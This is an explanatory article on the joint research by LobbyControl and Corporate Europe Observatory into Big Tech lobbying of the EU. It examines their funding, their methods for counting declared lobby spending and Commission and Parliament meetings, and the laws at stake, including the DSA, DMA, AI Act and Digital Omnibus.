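# LobbyControl and Corporate Europe Observatory: joint research on Big Tech lobbying in the EU

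## The two organisations and how they divide the work

LobbyControl and Corporate Europe Observatory are two non-profit groups that research corporate lobbying and campaign for tighter rules on it. LobbyControl works from Cologne and Berlin, and Corporate Europe Observatory is based in Brussels. Since 2021 they have published joint studies of how the technology industry lobbies the European Union, especially on laws about online platforms, personal data and artificial intelligence. They draw mostly on companies' declarations in a public lobby register, the European Commission's lists of meetings, and documents that officials release on request.

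Both groups take sides in the debates they study. They want certain laws kept and enforced, and they publish their findings to help achieve this. So it matters who funds them, what they ask for and where their data come from.

### Size and money

LobbyControl is a registered association that had 8,590 members, all individuals, at the end of 2025. For that year it declared lobbying costs of €410,001 to €420,000 and the equivalent of 2.82 full-time lobbying staff, according to its entry in the German lobby register, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026). Those figures cover only its lobbying of the German parliament and federal government. The association as a whole is much larger, with about €1.1 million in membership fees and a little over €1 million in donations in 2025. The only donor large enough that the register required its name was the Schöpflin Stiftung,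 a foundation in Lörrach, which gave €150,001 to €160,000.

Corporate Europe Observatory has worked since 1997, by its own account in *I have a request*, and on much more than technology: farming, food safety, energy, trade and finance as well. In *25 years of CEO* (2022) it recalls a report on conflicts of interest at the EU's food safety agency, after which the European Parliament refused to approve the agency's budget. The 2024 version of Corporate Europe Observatory's *Who we are* names 14 people on the team. Only one of them, the researcher Bram Vranken, has Big Tech listed as a work area. (Big Tech here means the largest platform companies, chiefly Google, Amazon, Meta, Apple and Microsoft.)

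A comparable lobby budget for Corporate Europe Observatory is available only for 2020, when it declared €100,000 to €199,999 and the equivalent of 2.75 full-time staff, spread over ten people, according to LobbyFacts' *Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)*. Since September 2021, organisations that call themselves non-commercial have been unable to enter a lobby budget in the EU register, and they give their whole budget and main funders instead. The two groups' staff numbers are almost identical, but they are weak evidence of which group is the larger lobbyist because they are five years apart and cover lobbying of different governments.

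Corporate Europe Observatory relies on foundation grants and individual donations. It reported €980,178 in secured grants for 2023. Its list of funders for 2024 includes the Adessium Foundation (€149,000), the Open Society Initiative for Europe (€129,570) and the Isvara Foundation (€100,000). It also includes Reset, which gave €70,167 and has a stated aim of stopping Big Tech companies "from profiting off public harm".

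Neither group appears to depend on EU money, though only Corporate Europe Observatory explicitly refuses it. Its funding policy rules out grants from EU institutions and corporations, and on the donation page of LobbyFacts, the two groups' shared database, it says it also refuses money from governments. LobbyControl says on that page only that independent funding is its foundation, but it declared in its register entry that it had received no public grant above €10,000 in 2025.

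This became a political issue in early 2025, when right-wing politicians and some media attacked environmental groups over the €15 million they received from the EU funding programme LIFE. In Corporate Europe Observatory's press release *When industry wish-list becomes policy* (2025), it and LobbyControl dismissed the affair as a "non-story" and compared the sum with the hundreds of millions that companies declare for lobbying.

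### What lobbyists and officials must disclose

The EU Transparency Register is a public list, run by the Commission, the Parliament and the Council, in which organisations that lobby the EU describe themselves. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's guide for journalists, *Investigating EU lobbying* (2025), it covers money spent, numbers of lobbyists and Parliament access badges, topics, and meetings with the Commission's leadership. The register lists more than 17,500 organisations, including over 8,250 companies and trade associations and fewer than 4,750 NGOs, according to LobbyControl and Corporate Europe Observatory's joint report *The EU’s 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026).

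Companies and trade associations in the register must report their yearly lobbying costs as a range, for example €100,000 to €199,999. Lobby consultancies and law firms must report what each client paid them. All registrants must update their entries at least once a year, but there is no common date, so any total drawn from the register mixes financial years.

Registration is legally voluntary. The EU institutions offer incentives to join, and a secretariat checks entries and can have them corrected or removed, but it cannot impose fines. Much of the two groups' criticism of the register is based on these limits.

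The Commission has a separate duty to publish meetings with lobbyists, which applies to commissioners, their cabinets (personal staff) and directors-general (heads of departments). According to LobbyFacts, the duty has also covered officials with management functions since 1 January 2025. Meetings with officials below that level are not listed. Even so, Transparency International EU's *New data, more corporate access?* (2025) rated the Commission's rules well ahead of those of its peers. In its Deutscher Bundestag entry, LobbyControl asks the German government to publish ministers' lobby meetings too and cites the Commission's practice as a model.

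Researchers can look for information missing from the register and the meeting lists by filing an access-to-documents request, a formal request under EU or national law for papers and emails that an authority holds.

### The laws in question

The Commission proposes EU laws. The Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, then amend and adopt them. A company that wants to change a bill can therefore lobby in Brussels and in the national capitals at once, which is part of the reason a German group and a Brussels group can help each other.

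The Commission presented the Digital Services Act (DSA) and the Digital Markets Act (DMA) together in December 2020. The DSA sets out platforms' duties over illegal content and advertising, and holds very large platforms responsible for wider "systemic" risks, such as those from the algorithms that rank what each user sees. The DMA applies only to dominant platforms, called gatekeepers. *The Lobby Network* (Bank, Duffy and colleagues, 2021) gives examples from the proposal: a gatekeeper may not merge the personal data it collects across its services or put its own products first in search results.

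Both acts are now in force, and the EU's current round of deregulation has not changed their texts. But LobbyControl and Corporate Europe Observatory write that enforcement is being delayed and weakened. They cite a €1 billion DMA fine against Google, which Commission President Ursula von der Leyen intervened to postpone in March 2026, reportedly to avoid American retaliation.

The AI Act regulates AI systems by level of risk and sets duties for general-purpose AI models, the kind that underlie chatbots. It is also law, but the EU has since reopened it for amendment.

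The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on 19 November 2025. In EU usage, an omnibus is a package that changes several existing laws at once. The Digital Omnibus would amend the AI Act, the Data Act, the cookie rules and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data (Rijo, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, 2026). The Commission argues that the package would reduce paperwork. It told reporters, including RTÉ's, that businesses would save up to €5 billion by 2029 while Europe kept its high standards of data protection and safety.

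The AI and data parts of the package moved separately in 2026. In July, Stan (2026) reported in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* that the EU's drive was delaying the AI Act, and that industry complained deregulation was too slow while digital-rights groups complained it went too far. The data part is further behind, and its changes to the GDPR are not yet law. The member states agreed their position only on 21 October 2026. Rudl (2026), in *EU-Länder einig beim Daten-Omnibus*, summed it up as more AI training and less data protection. Members of the Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*.

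### From a shared database to joint studies

The cooperation predates the Big Tech studies and is based on LobbyFacts, an online database that has collected the register's data daily since 2012. The official register does not keep past entries in the same way, so researchers can use LobbyFacts to see what a company declared five or ten years ago. The database also includes the meetings the Commission publishes, and lets users rank organisations by spending or number of meetings. Friends of the Earth Europe was an early partner, as IBTimes UK's *EU's Biggest Spending Lobbyists are Revealed* shows, but LobbyFacts now belongs to LobbyControl and Corporate Europe Observatory alone. They warn that the database copies the official sources, including their errors.

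Corporate Europe Observatory made the first move on Big Tech by itself. On 23 September 2020 it published a study of lobbying by Google, Amazon, Facebook, Apple and Microsoft, which Agence Europe's *Corporate Europe Observatory concerned about digital giants’ heavy lobbying* reported at the time. The study drew on LobbyFacts and already covered spending, Commission meetings and the companies' ties to think tanks. The joint work took up all of these, on a much larger set of companies, from the following summer:

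- August 2021: *The Lobby Network*, the first joint Big Tech study, on the digital industry and its lobbying over the DSA and DMA.
- 11 September 2023: an update of the 2021 spending figures, listed in LobbyFacts' *Latest Stories*.
- 24 November 2023: a profile of Amazon's lobbying, made with the Dutch research group SOMO and announced by Corporate Europe Observatory (2023).
- 2024: LobbyControl and Corporate Europe Observatory's *Is Big Tech lobbying you?*, a short briefing for new members of the European Parliament.
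- 24 February 2025: Corporate Europe Observatory's *The EU’s lobby league table* (2025), a joint ranking of the biggest corporate lobby spenders in all industries.
- 29 October 2025: a new count of the digital industry's spending, covered in Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (2025).
- January 2026: Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back* (2026), which compares the Digital Omnibus with lobby papers.
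- June 2026: *The EU’s 2026 Corporate Lobby League*, the second league table.
- 28 October 2026: Duffy (2026), in *Die Kampagne von Big Tech gegen den Datenschutz in Europa*, an investigation of lobbying on the data part of the Omnibus, with Vranken as co-author.

Unlike the others, the briefing for parliamentarians is closer to a leaflet than a study. It names four associations that, in the two groups' view, pose as representatives of small firms while taking Big Tech money. It also offers guided walks past lobby offices in Brussels and directs readers to LobbyLeaks, where they can confidentially report suspicious lobbying.

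Readers easily confuse the joint reports with those of one group. The two organisations jointly published the January and October 2026 work on AI and the Omnibus. It is less clear whether *Coded for Privileged Access*, a widely read April 2025 report on the code of practice for general-purpose AI, is also joint. Brave New Europe republished it under Corporate Europe Observatory's name, but that is weak evidence of who did the research. LobbyControl produced the *EU Lobby Report 2024*, which covers lobbying in general, on its own.

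### Who does what

No published agreement sets out how the two groups share the work, so the division has to be inferred from bylines, press contacts and the kind of material each group brings. Some of that inference is guesswork.

The joint publications usually pair one person from each side. The spokespeople for the 2021 study were Max Bank of LobbyControl and Margarida Silva of Corporate Europe Observatory, according to its press release, *Big Tech takes EU lobby spending to an all time high*. By the time of the 2023 Amazon profile, Silva was speaking for SOMO, and Vranken had taken over for Corporate Europe Observatory. Bank and Vranken were also the contacts for the parliamentary briefing. The February 2025 league table, which covers every industry, had a different pair, Vicky Cann in Brussels and Nina Katzemich at LobbyControl. The technology work therefore seems to depend on perhaps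 one or two people in each group at any time.

Corporate Europe Observatory is the natural lead on the Brussels institutions. It trains journalists to use the EU register and has filed its own complaint about the Omnibus with the European Ombudsman, who examines maladministration by EU bodies. In the complaint, it accused the Commission of having worked directly with tech lobbyists, according to The Brussels Times' *Fewer cookies*. The clearest evidence of access-to-documents requests also comes from Corporate Europe Observatory, which combined such requests with LobbyFacts data in a July 2023 article on the chemicals industry, listed among the LobbyFacts stories. LobbyControl may also file such requests, particularly under German law.

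LobbyControl covers the German government. Felix Duffy, who co-wrote both the 2021 study and the October 2026 investigation, is one of seven lobbyists LobbyControl lists in the German lobby register. The organisation also lobbies for a stricter version of the law behind that register. The October 2026 text on LobbyControl's website gives the German government a large role, and begins its account of that role with a speech in which Digital Minister Karsten Wildberger praised Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI.

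The two groups complain jointly to the EU register's secretariat. In 2023, they and SOMO announced a complaint about Amazon's declared budget, and the two groups made a broader one after the 2025 league table.

### What they campaign for

The two organisations' oldest shared demand is a legally binding EU register with real penalties for false entries. LobbyFacts adds two requests: that the Commission publish all meetings with lobbyists, including those held by junior officials, and that every registrant declare a yearly lobby budget. The budget requirement would also apply to Corporate Europe Observatory and close the gap in its figures since 2020.

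LobbyControl and Corporate Europe Observatory also want to limit lobbyists' access to officials. In the 2026 league report, they call for "lobby firewalls", rules that shield decisions from the industries they affect. They cite tobacco as a precedent because the EU institutions have already committed to keeping that industry's lobbyists at a distance, though the two groups consider the practice very imperfect. They want to extend the approach to climate and pollution policy and to digital rights, and they want the Commission to end privileged access for industry as a first step.

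The demand to break up dominant platforms is most explicit in LobbyControl's own campaigns. In *Jetzt Appell unterschreiben* (2025), LobbyControl petitions the EU to break up Google, arguing that the company abuses a monopoly and exploits users' data. When the two groups presented their first joint study in 2021, Bank made a milder demand for EU regulation to limit Big Tech's "excessive market power". In the German register, LobbyControl asks the federal government to enforce the DSA and DMA effectively, staff the responsible authorities properly, and tighten parts of competition law.

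## Counting money and staff from the lobby register

The two groups' most quoted figure is €151 million a year, which is what the digital industry declares spending on EU lobbying, according to their October 2025 study. The industry as counted here includes several hundred firms and associations, from Google to small software companies, so it is much wider than Big Tech. Earlier counts were €97 million in 2021 and €113 million in 2023. All three figures depend on which organisations the researchers include and how they convert the ranges declared in the Transparency Register into single numbers.

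### The 2021 method

Bank and colleagues explain their method in an annex to *The Lobby Network*. They first filtered the register for companies and groups with an interest in "digital economy and society", which gave 1,277 organisations on 12 April 2021. They repeated the search in May and June to pick up new entries and updated budgets.

Many of the 1,277 were not technology companies, because digital policy affects almost every large business. Bank and colleagues kept only firms that provide digital technology or services: hardware, software, telecommunications and information services. They left out banks, investment firms, holding companies and consultancies, except those they considered specialists in the digital economy, such as Accenture. They also left out publishers, broadcasters and postal companies.

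They then looked for firms the filter had missed. They added companies from the Forbes list of the top 100 digital companies and members of two international trade associations, but only those with a register entry. They also added the members of five European digital associations, including DigitalEurope and CCIA Europe, whether or not those members were registered. Finally, they added some companies from other industries with a special interest in the European digital market, such as Bayer and Bosch.

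Bank and colleagues counted 612 actors, but the €97 million does not cover all of them. The count includes 69 companies from other sectors whose budgets and staff were left out of the totals. It also includes 84 firms with no register entry and 18 whose entry gave no spending figure. Depending on how much these groups overlap, the €97 million covers between 441 and 510 organisations. Dividing it by 612 therefore gives too low an average.

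Bank and colleagues used the lower end of each declared range. The one exception was the bottom band, from zero to €9,999, where they took the middle. The ten biggest spenders show how the sum works:

- Google: €5.75 million
- Facebook (now Meta): €5.5 million
- Microsoft: €5.25 million
- Apple: €3.5 million
- Huawei: €3 million
- Amazon: €2.75 million
- IBM, Intel, Qualcomm and Vodafone: €1.75 million each

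The ten companies together declared €32.75 million, about a third of the industry's total. All ten figures are multiples of €250,000, which suggests that the bands at this level are €250,000 wide. If so, counting the upper end of each band instead of the lower would add at most €2.5 million, or less than 8%. The choice matters much more for small spenders, because a firm that declares €100,000 to €199,999 may have spent almost twice what the study counts. Three quarters of the companies had budgets below €200,000.

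### From €97 million to €151 million

| | 2021 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared lobby budgets | €97 million | €113 million | €151 million |
| Firms and associations | 612 | 651 (565 in the 2025 study) | 733 |
| Ten biggest spenders | €32.75 million | €40 million | €49 million |
| Meta | €5.5 million | €8 million | €10 million |
| Lobbyists, full-time equivalent | no comparable figure | 699 | 890 |

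The later studies treat the ranges in the same way. *Big Tech lobby power in Brussels continues to grow*, Corporate Europe Observatory's announcement of the 2023 update, gives the same rule as the 2021 annex. For 2025, *Sharp rise in lobbying expenditure*, a translated German news report, confirms that the groups again used the lowest value of each range and €5,000 for the bottom band.

The number of companies and associations is less consistent. In 2023 the groups reported 651, but their 2025 study gives 565 for the same year. A Computerworld España article republished by Mincom, Cuba's communications ministry, and *Big Tech has allocated 151 million euros to undermine EU legislation* (Marinescu, 2025) also give the lower number. The difference of 86 is close to the 84 unregistered firms in the 2021 sample, so the groups may have stopped counting firms without a register entry. This is a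 guess, but it would explain why the money total for 2023 did not change.

Declared spending rose by 33.6% from 2023 to 2025, but the explanation for the growth depends on which starting count of actors is used. Starting from 651, there were about 13% more actors and 19% more money per actor. Starting from 565, there were about 30% more actors and only 3% more money per actor. The second split is probably better, because the groups themselves compare 565 with 733.

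Inflation accounts for some of the increase. Budgets declared in 2023 mostly cover 2022, and those declared in 2025 mostly cover 2024. Consumer prices in the euro area rose by about 8% between those two years, so the industry's total grew by about 24% in real terms. Using the count of 565 as the base, the average actor's budget fell slightly in real terms. Over the whole period since the first study, the 55.6% increase is about 30% after inflation.

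Most of the recent growth seems to come from new names in the register. Some are newcomers to Brussels. The 2025 study mentions OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha, and hundreds of companies joined the fight over the code of practice for general-purpose AI. But the study also points to a rule change. Since December 2024, companies have had to register to meet mid-level Commission officials, not only the most senior ones. A firm that had lobbied such officials for years without registering would now appear in the count as growth.

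Kroet (2025), in *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims*, lists the ten biggest spenders as Meta, Microsoft, Apple, Amazon, Qualcomm, Google, DigitalEurope, Telefónica, Intel and Samsung. The top ten's combined spending rose by €9 million, less than a quarter of the industry's €38 million increase, and their share of the total fell from about 35% to 32%. This comparison slightly overstates the top ten's growth, because the 2021 ranking contained only companies, while Kroet's list includes DigitalEurope, a trade association.

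Amazon had the largest reported increase between 2023 and 2025, €4.27 million. Part of that increase may be fuller reporting of existing lobbying after the 2023 complaint about its budget. The Brussels Times' *Big Tech lobby spending hits new record in Brussels, claims report* includes replies from Amazon and DigitalEurope, neither of which disputes the figures. Amazon said it engages on issues that matter to its customers and sellers. DigitalEurope's director-general, Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, attributed the association's growth to the digitalisation of European industries such as manufacturing, defence and healthcare.

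The 2025 study also found that Big Tech spends more than €9 million a year on consultancies, led by Amazon with €2.84 million. The €151 million already includes this spending. LobbyControl's *Methodenblatt EU-Lobbyreport 2024* (2024) explains that the register's rules require companies to include such fees in their own lobby budgets, so adding the consultancies' income would count the same money twice.

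Trade associations may cause a similar problem, which the method does not remove. They are funded largely by members' fees, and the studies count both the associations and their members. When the groups judge whether a company's declared budget is plausible, they include association fees among the costs the budget should cover. If companies do report those fees, the total counts some money twice.

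### Lobbyists: heads and working time

The studies count staff in two different units, so comparing their figures requires care. The 2023 and 2025 figures are full-time equivalents (FTE), which count two half-time lobbyists as one. By that measure, the industry's lobbyists increased by 27%, from 699 to 890, and now outnumber the members of the European Parliament.

The 2021 study's figure of 1,452 lobbyists almost certainly counts people rather than full-time equivalents (FTE), so the apparent drop of more than a third since then is not evidence that the industry cut its staff. Bank and colleagues report more than 140 lobbyists for the ten largest firms, but the FTE they list for five of those firms (Facebook, Huawei, Microsoft, Google and Amazon) total only 50.5.

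Dividing declared spending by FTE staff gives a check on the spending data that does not depend on the number of actors. Declared spending per full-time-equivalent lobbyist rose 5%, from about €162,000 to €170,000, which is less than inflation. This is consistent with the industry paying for more lobbyists, or declaring more of them, rather than spending much more on each.

### The million-euro league tables

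The groups' league tables cover all industries, but only companies and trade associations that declare at least €1 million a year. The researchers take all of these entries on a given day, remove those they find implausibly high, and sort the rest by industry. They again use the lower end of each range and leave out consultancies and law firms.

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl started with 175 entries for the first table, dated 8 February 2025. They removed twelve for suspected over-reporting and one as wrongly categorised. The remaining 162 organisations declared €343 million. For the second table, dated 11 May 2026, they removed 16 of 189 entries, leaving 173 organisations, which declared €381.75 million.

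Technology accounts for €73 million of the 2026 total, from 23 organisations. The €151 million figure is higher because it also includes all the firms below the threshold. If we ignore the seven months between the two counts, the other 710 or so actors would account for €78 million, an average of about €110,000. That is plausible for an industry in which most firms have small budgets.

According to the 2026 league table, its 173 organisations declared 48.85% more spending than they did in 2020. This comparison tends to overstate growth because it selects organisations by their spending at the end of the period. If one firm raises its budget from €500,000 to €1.5 million while another cuts its from €1.5 million to €500,000, their combined spending stays the same. But only the first firm, whose spending tripled, would be in the table.

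The International Capital Market Association, for example, declared €350,000 in 2020 and €2.5 million in 2026, and all of that increase counts towards the growth figure. Organisations that used to declare more than €1 million but now declare less are left out of the figures for both years. A fairer test would compare all organisations above the threshold in 2020 with all those above it in 2026.

The distortion is probably modest for technology. The groups write that the number of tech organisations at this level has not increased since 2020, whereas the number in finance rose from 27 to 37. The tech organisations' declared budgets rose by 57.8%, close to the 55.6% rise between 2021 and 2025 in the digital industry studies, which made a new count each time. Neither figure is adjusted for inflation, which was a little over 20% between the years that the 2020 and 2026 declarations mostly cover.

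The measured growth in a company's lobbying spending depends heavily on the starting year. Pisonero Hernández (2026), in *Tech giants top lobbying spending*, reports increases since 2020 of 414% for Amazon, 300% for Apple and 135% for Meta. Measured from the budgets in the 2021 study, the increases are about 227%, 129% and 82%. Meta's latest figure may also be too low. The 2026 table lists it as "€10 million+", which suggests that the register's top band has no upper limit, so further increases could go unrecorded.

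### Technology against other industries

In 2021 Bank and colleagues wrote that tech spent more on lobbying the EU than any other sector, ahead of pharmaceuticals, fossil fuels, finance and chemicals. Google, Facebook and Microsoft were the three biggest corporate spenders in Brussels. Apple came sixth, behind Bayer and Shell, and Amazon came fifteenth. Agence Europe reported that by October 2025, five of the six highest-spending companies were tech firms.

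How far ahead tech is depends on the comparison. According to the 2025 study, the top ten digital companies spend three times as much as the top ten in pharmaceuticals, in finance or in the car industry, and twice as much as those in energy. The 2026 league table gives a much narrower lead:

| Industry | Declared by organisations at €1 million or more | Change since 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | €73 million | +58% |
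| Finance | €66.75 million | +37% |
| Energy | €52 million | +63% |
| Chemicals and agri-business | €46.5 million | +61% |
| Cross-sector business groups | €32.5 million | +39% |

Here tech is only 9% ahead of finance, probably because finance lobbies more through associations, such as the Association for Financial Markets in Europe (€6 million), and spreads its money over 37 organisations, compared with 23 for tech. A ranking of the ten largest spenders favours an industry with a few very large spenders. The chemical industry shows the same pattern. Meta has the largest budget of any company, but the European Chemical Industry Council, a trade association, declares more, at €12.29 million.

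The league table is the fairer comparison because it applies one threshold to every industry. It supports the claim that tech spends the most, but not the idea that tech is unique. Spending by the energy and chemicals industries grew by a slightly higher percentage, although tech added the most money.

### Errors in both directions

All of these totals depend on the accuracy of the declarations. In Corporate Europe Observatory's *Complaint to EU lobby transparency register* (2022), the group and LobbyControl challenged about 430 entries. The register's secretariat found that only 3% had been correct from the outset. Registrants corrected 59%, and the secretariat removed the remaining 38%. The groups had selected entries that looked implausible, so these figures don't indicate the error rate of the register as a whole.

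The 2025 complaint is more useful because the amounts are public. The groups challenged 28 organisations for declaring too little or too much. According to The Brussels Times' *Major companies found to be misreporting EU lobbying spending*, 17 had to update their figures, seven were removed from the register, and four confirmed that their figures were right. None paid a penalty.

The groups put the resulting changes at €47.745 million. But this sum mixes increases and decreases:

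- Additions by organisations that had declared too little: €2.45 million.
- Reductions by organisations that had declared too much: €23.145 million.
- Budgets in entries that the register deleted: €22.15 million.

The complaint lowered the register's declared total by about €42.8 million. Only about 5% of the changes concerned under-reporting. One of the deleted entries belonged to Charleroi Entreprendre, a Belgian business-support organisation that had declared up to €2 million despite having no Parliament passes or registered lobby meetings.

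This fits poorly with the groups' view that under-reporting is the more serious problem and that their totals are therefore too low. It has little effect on the league table, because the groups had already removed the suspected over-reporters. The corrections would have raised the 2025 total slightly, since Nestlé added €850,000 and Yara, a fertiliser company, added €600,000, which took both above €1 million.

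The digital industry studies are more vulnerable to over-reporting. The 2021 annex describes no similar check for implausibly high budgets, so a technology firm that overstates its budget could inflate the total. Kontomatik, a Polish software company, was among the suspected over-reporters in February 2025. The secretariat had dealt with that complaint by July, before the October study, but no such clean-up of million-euro entries preceded the 2021 and 2023 totals.

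The totals are probably still too low. They use the lower end of each declared range, which undercounts spending wherever the declarations are accurate. The register also often misses the lobbying of national governments on EU laws. The league tables exclude organisations below €1 million, whereas LobbyControl put declared EU lobbying by all organisations at €1.3 billion in 2024.

For under-reporting itself, the groups rely on entries whose parts do not seem to fit together. In the 2026 report they give these examples, among others:

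- Danone, the food company, declares €50,000 to €99,999 for a Brussels office, at least 2.5 FTE and numerous association memberships. It puts its payments to one consultancy, Acumen Public Affairs, in the same range as its whole budget, yet Acumen does not list Danone as a client. Until February 2026 Danone had declared €400,000 to €499,999.
- KLM declares €100,000 to €199,999 for a Brussels office and 3 FTE.
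- Leonardo, an Italian arms manufacturer, declares €300,000 to €399,999 for a Brussels office and 7 FTE.

Even at the top of their ranges, these budgets come to about €40,000 per full-time lobbyist at Danone, €67,000 at KLM and €57,000 at Leonardo, compared with an average of about €170,000 in the digital industry. The gap makes the groups' suspicion reasonable, especially for Danone, but doesn't prove it, since a company can also overstate its staff. A budget that is too low is also harder to spot than an absurdly high one, so the proven under-reporting may be small mainly because outsiders struggle to detect it.

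There is even less evidence for technology companies. Danone, KLM and Leonardo are all in other industries. Oracle was the only tech company among the under-reporters that The Brussels Times named after the 2025 complaint, and most of the smaller cases on that list involved about €100,000 each.

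## Counting meetings and access to officials

LobbyControl and Corporate Europe Observatory count meetings to find out which officials companies' lobbyists reach, since declared budgets show only what the companies pay for lobbying. Each entry in the Commission's published lists gives a date, the officials present, the organisation they met and a subject. Many members of the European Parliament (MEPs) publish similar entries. The researchers search the subjects for keywords, sort the organisations by type and compare each type's share of the meetings.

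A keyword search finds only what officials wrote down, and MEPs often write very little. According to Transparency International EU's *MEPs and their lobby meetings, one year in*, "exchange of views" is among the most common subjects in their entries, and 88 MEPs had not declared any meetings since taking office. The organisation types come from the Transparency Register, so they don't cover the about 29,000 meetings that MEPs have held with unregistered organisations, as Andersen (2026) reports in *Big Tech satsar miljoner på att påverka EU*.

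Other contacts leave no entry. The 2021 study could draw only on the top-level meetings that the Commission had to publish at the time, so it misses meetings with lower-ranking officials, who do much of the drafting. Researchers can request records of these meetings, as Max Bank of LobbyControl did for that study, but they need to know roughly what to ask for. Phone calls and conversations at receptions are rarely recorded.

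Late in the AI Act negotiations, Corporate Europe Observatory warned that major member states, under pressure from Big Tech and their own industries, were pushing to leave the most advanced models unregulated. The Commission's meeting lists would show almost none of that pressure, and most national governments publish no comparable lists.

### The DSA and DMA meetings

For the 2021 study, Bank and colleagues searched the Commission's lists from late 2019 onward, when von der Leyen's first Commission took office. Their keywords were the names and abbreviations of the two acts, "platforms", "platform regulation" and competition policy in the context of digitalisation. They needed the broader terms because the Commission did not present the acts until December 2020, but a word like "platforms" may also have matched meetings on other subjects.

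They found 271 meetings:

- Companies: 132
- Trade and business associations: 70
- NGOs, consumer organisations and trade unions: 52
- Lobby consultancies: 6
- Think tanks, public bodies and others: 11

Companies and their associations had 202 meetings, or 75% of the total. The true figure is probably slightly higher, because consultancies mostly represent businesses. GPlus, the consultancy with the most meetings, worked for the chipmaker Qualcomm and for Booking.com.

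Two officials, Filomena Chirico and Werner Stengg, held 158 of the 271 meetings. Chirico worked in the cabinet of Thierry Breton, the internal market commissioner, and Stengg in the cabinet of Margrethe Vestager, who was responsible for digital policy. Both told LobbyControl and Corporate Europe Observatory that they had made an extra effort to include civil society, for instance by double-checking the positions of consumer organisations.

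The study's figures on a public consultation partly support their answer. In 2020 the Commission consulted on a "new competition tool", an early component of the DMA. Anyone could respond, but NGOs, consumer organisations and unions sent only about 12% of the submissions, while businesses sent 65%. Public-interest groups had a larger share of the meetings (19%), so officials' choice of whom to see is unlikely to explain the whole imbalance. Fewer of these groups have the staff to take part.

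The study's breakdown by commissioner is less convincing. Bank and colleagues single out Vestager's portfolio because almost 80% of its 102 meetings were with industry, compared with 60% of 107 for Breton's. Together, that is about 146 business meetings. The remaining 56 would have to come from the 62 meetings held by everyone else, a share of 90%. Either von der Leyen's cabinet and the other portfolios had an even higher share of industry meetings than Vestager's, or one of the percentages is wrong.

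### Industry and Big Tech

The 75% figure covers all business, and the companies in it did not all want the same thing. These were the most frequent visitors:

- Google: 9 meetings
- Facebook and BEUC, the European consumer organisation: 7 each
- Microsoft and Schibsted, a Norwegian media group: 6 each
- Spotify, DigitalEurope and ENPA, a newspaper publishers' association: 5 each
- Booking.com, TikTok, Snap, the magazine publishers' association EMMA, the campaign groups Avaaz and European Digital Rights, and the Center for Democracy and Technology: 4 each

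Bank and colleagues count twelve of these fifteen as business interests. The twelve include the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank that gets only part of its funding from Big Tech, so eleven would be a safer count.

Google, Facebook and Microsoft had 22 meetings between them. Apple and Amazon are not on the list, so each had at most four. The five largest platform companies therefore had at most 30 of the 271 meetings, or about 11%. Spotify, Schibsted and the two publishers' associations had 20.

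Those four had good reason to want a strict DMA. Spotify had filed a competition complaint against Apple in 2019 over App Store terms. Publishers depend on Google and Facebook for readers and compete with them for advertising. The count does not record what they asked for in these meetings, because it groups lobbyists by type and not by their position on the DMA. Booking.com is harder to place because it was a European company in 2021, but the Commission named it a gatekeeper in 2024.

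The count is good evidence that business dominated the Commission's meetings on the two acts, but much weaker evidence that Big Tech did. However, counting only direct meetings understates Big Tech's presence, because associations such as DigitalEurope also represent it.

### Five companies in six months

The 2025 study avoids this problem by counting only meetings with Big Tech. From January to June 2025, Big Tech companies had 146 meetings with high-level Commission staff and 232 with MEPs, according to passages quoted in 9to5Mac's *Apple spent $8M lobbying the EU last year and had 76 meetings*. Together, the companies averaged about three meetings per working day.

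The figures for Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft add up to 170 for the Commission and 240 for the Parliament, which is more than these totals. The most likely explanation is that a meeting with two of the companies counts once in the totals but twice in the company figures.

AI was the most frequent subject at the meetings, according to MLex's *Tech lobby's expenditure in EU hit record high* (2025). Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules* adds that the code of practice for general-purpose AI, then in its last months of drafting, was often on the agenda.

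In the 2021 figures, the same five companies had 160 high-level meetings on all subjects in roughly the first year and a half of the previous Commission, or about nine a month. In early 2025 they had 28 a month. Some of this threefold increase comes from better disclosure if the groups included meetings held by lower-ranking managers, which the Commission began publishing on 1 January 2025, the first day of the new count. The pandemic may also have kept the earlier figure down.

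A similar problem affects a claim in LobbyControl and Corporate Europe Observatory's January 2026 analysis of the Digital Omnibus, quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU digital omnibus reflects key lobbying messaging from large tech companies*. The claim is that Meta had met MEPs from three political groups on the right and far right 38 times since the 2024 election, but had met a far-right MEP only once in the whole previous term. The Parliament extended its disclosure duty to all MEPs only in 2023, and the far right won more seats in 2024. Those two changes probably can't explain a rise from one to 38, but they make the baseline of one unreliable.

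### The Financial Times count

In October 2026 the Financial Times published its own count, made by matching the register with the meeting records of the Commission and the Parliament. It covers the roughly 27 months since the June 2024 election. The table shows its results, as Andersen reports them, next to the two groups' figures for early 2025.

| | Commission, Jan–June 2025 | MEPs, Jan–June 2025 | Both, Jan–June 2025 | Financial Times, since June 2024 |
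|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 43 | 49 | 92 | 239 |
| Meta | 27 | 63 | 90 | not reported |
| Google | 35 | 47 | 82 | 302 |
| Apple | 29 | 47 | 76 | 257 |
| Microsoft | 36 | 34 | 70 | not reported |

The two counts are similar in scale but rank the companies differently. Google averaged about 14 meetings a month in the groups' count and 11 in the newspaper's, which includes the slow months before the new Commission took office in December 2024. Amazon ranks above Google and Apple in the groups' count but below both in the newspaper's. This could be because the counts cover different periods or assign subsidiaries to parent companies differently. The newspaper checked its data by hand after finding errors and gaps, and calls its figures estimates. Its count is an independent check on the groups' counting, but not on the official records, because both counts rely on them.

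Google, Apple and Amazon each had more meetings than any European company. Two environmental groups, WWF with 431 meetings and Transport & Environment with 410, had more than any of the three. Business as a whole accounted for just over 63% of the meetings with registered organisations.

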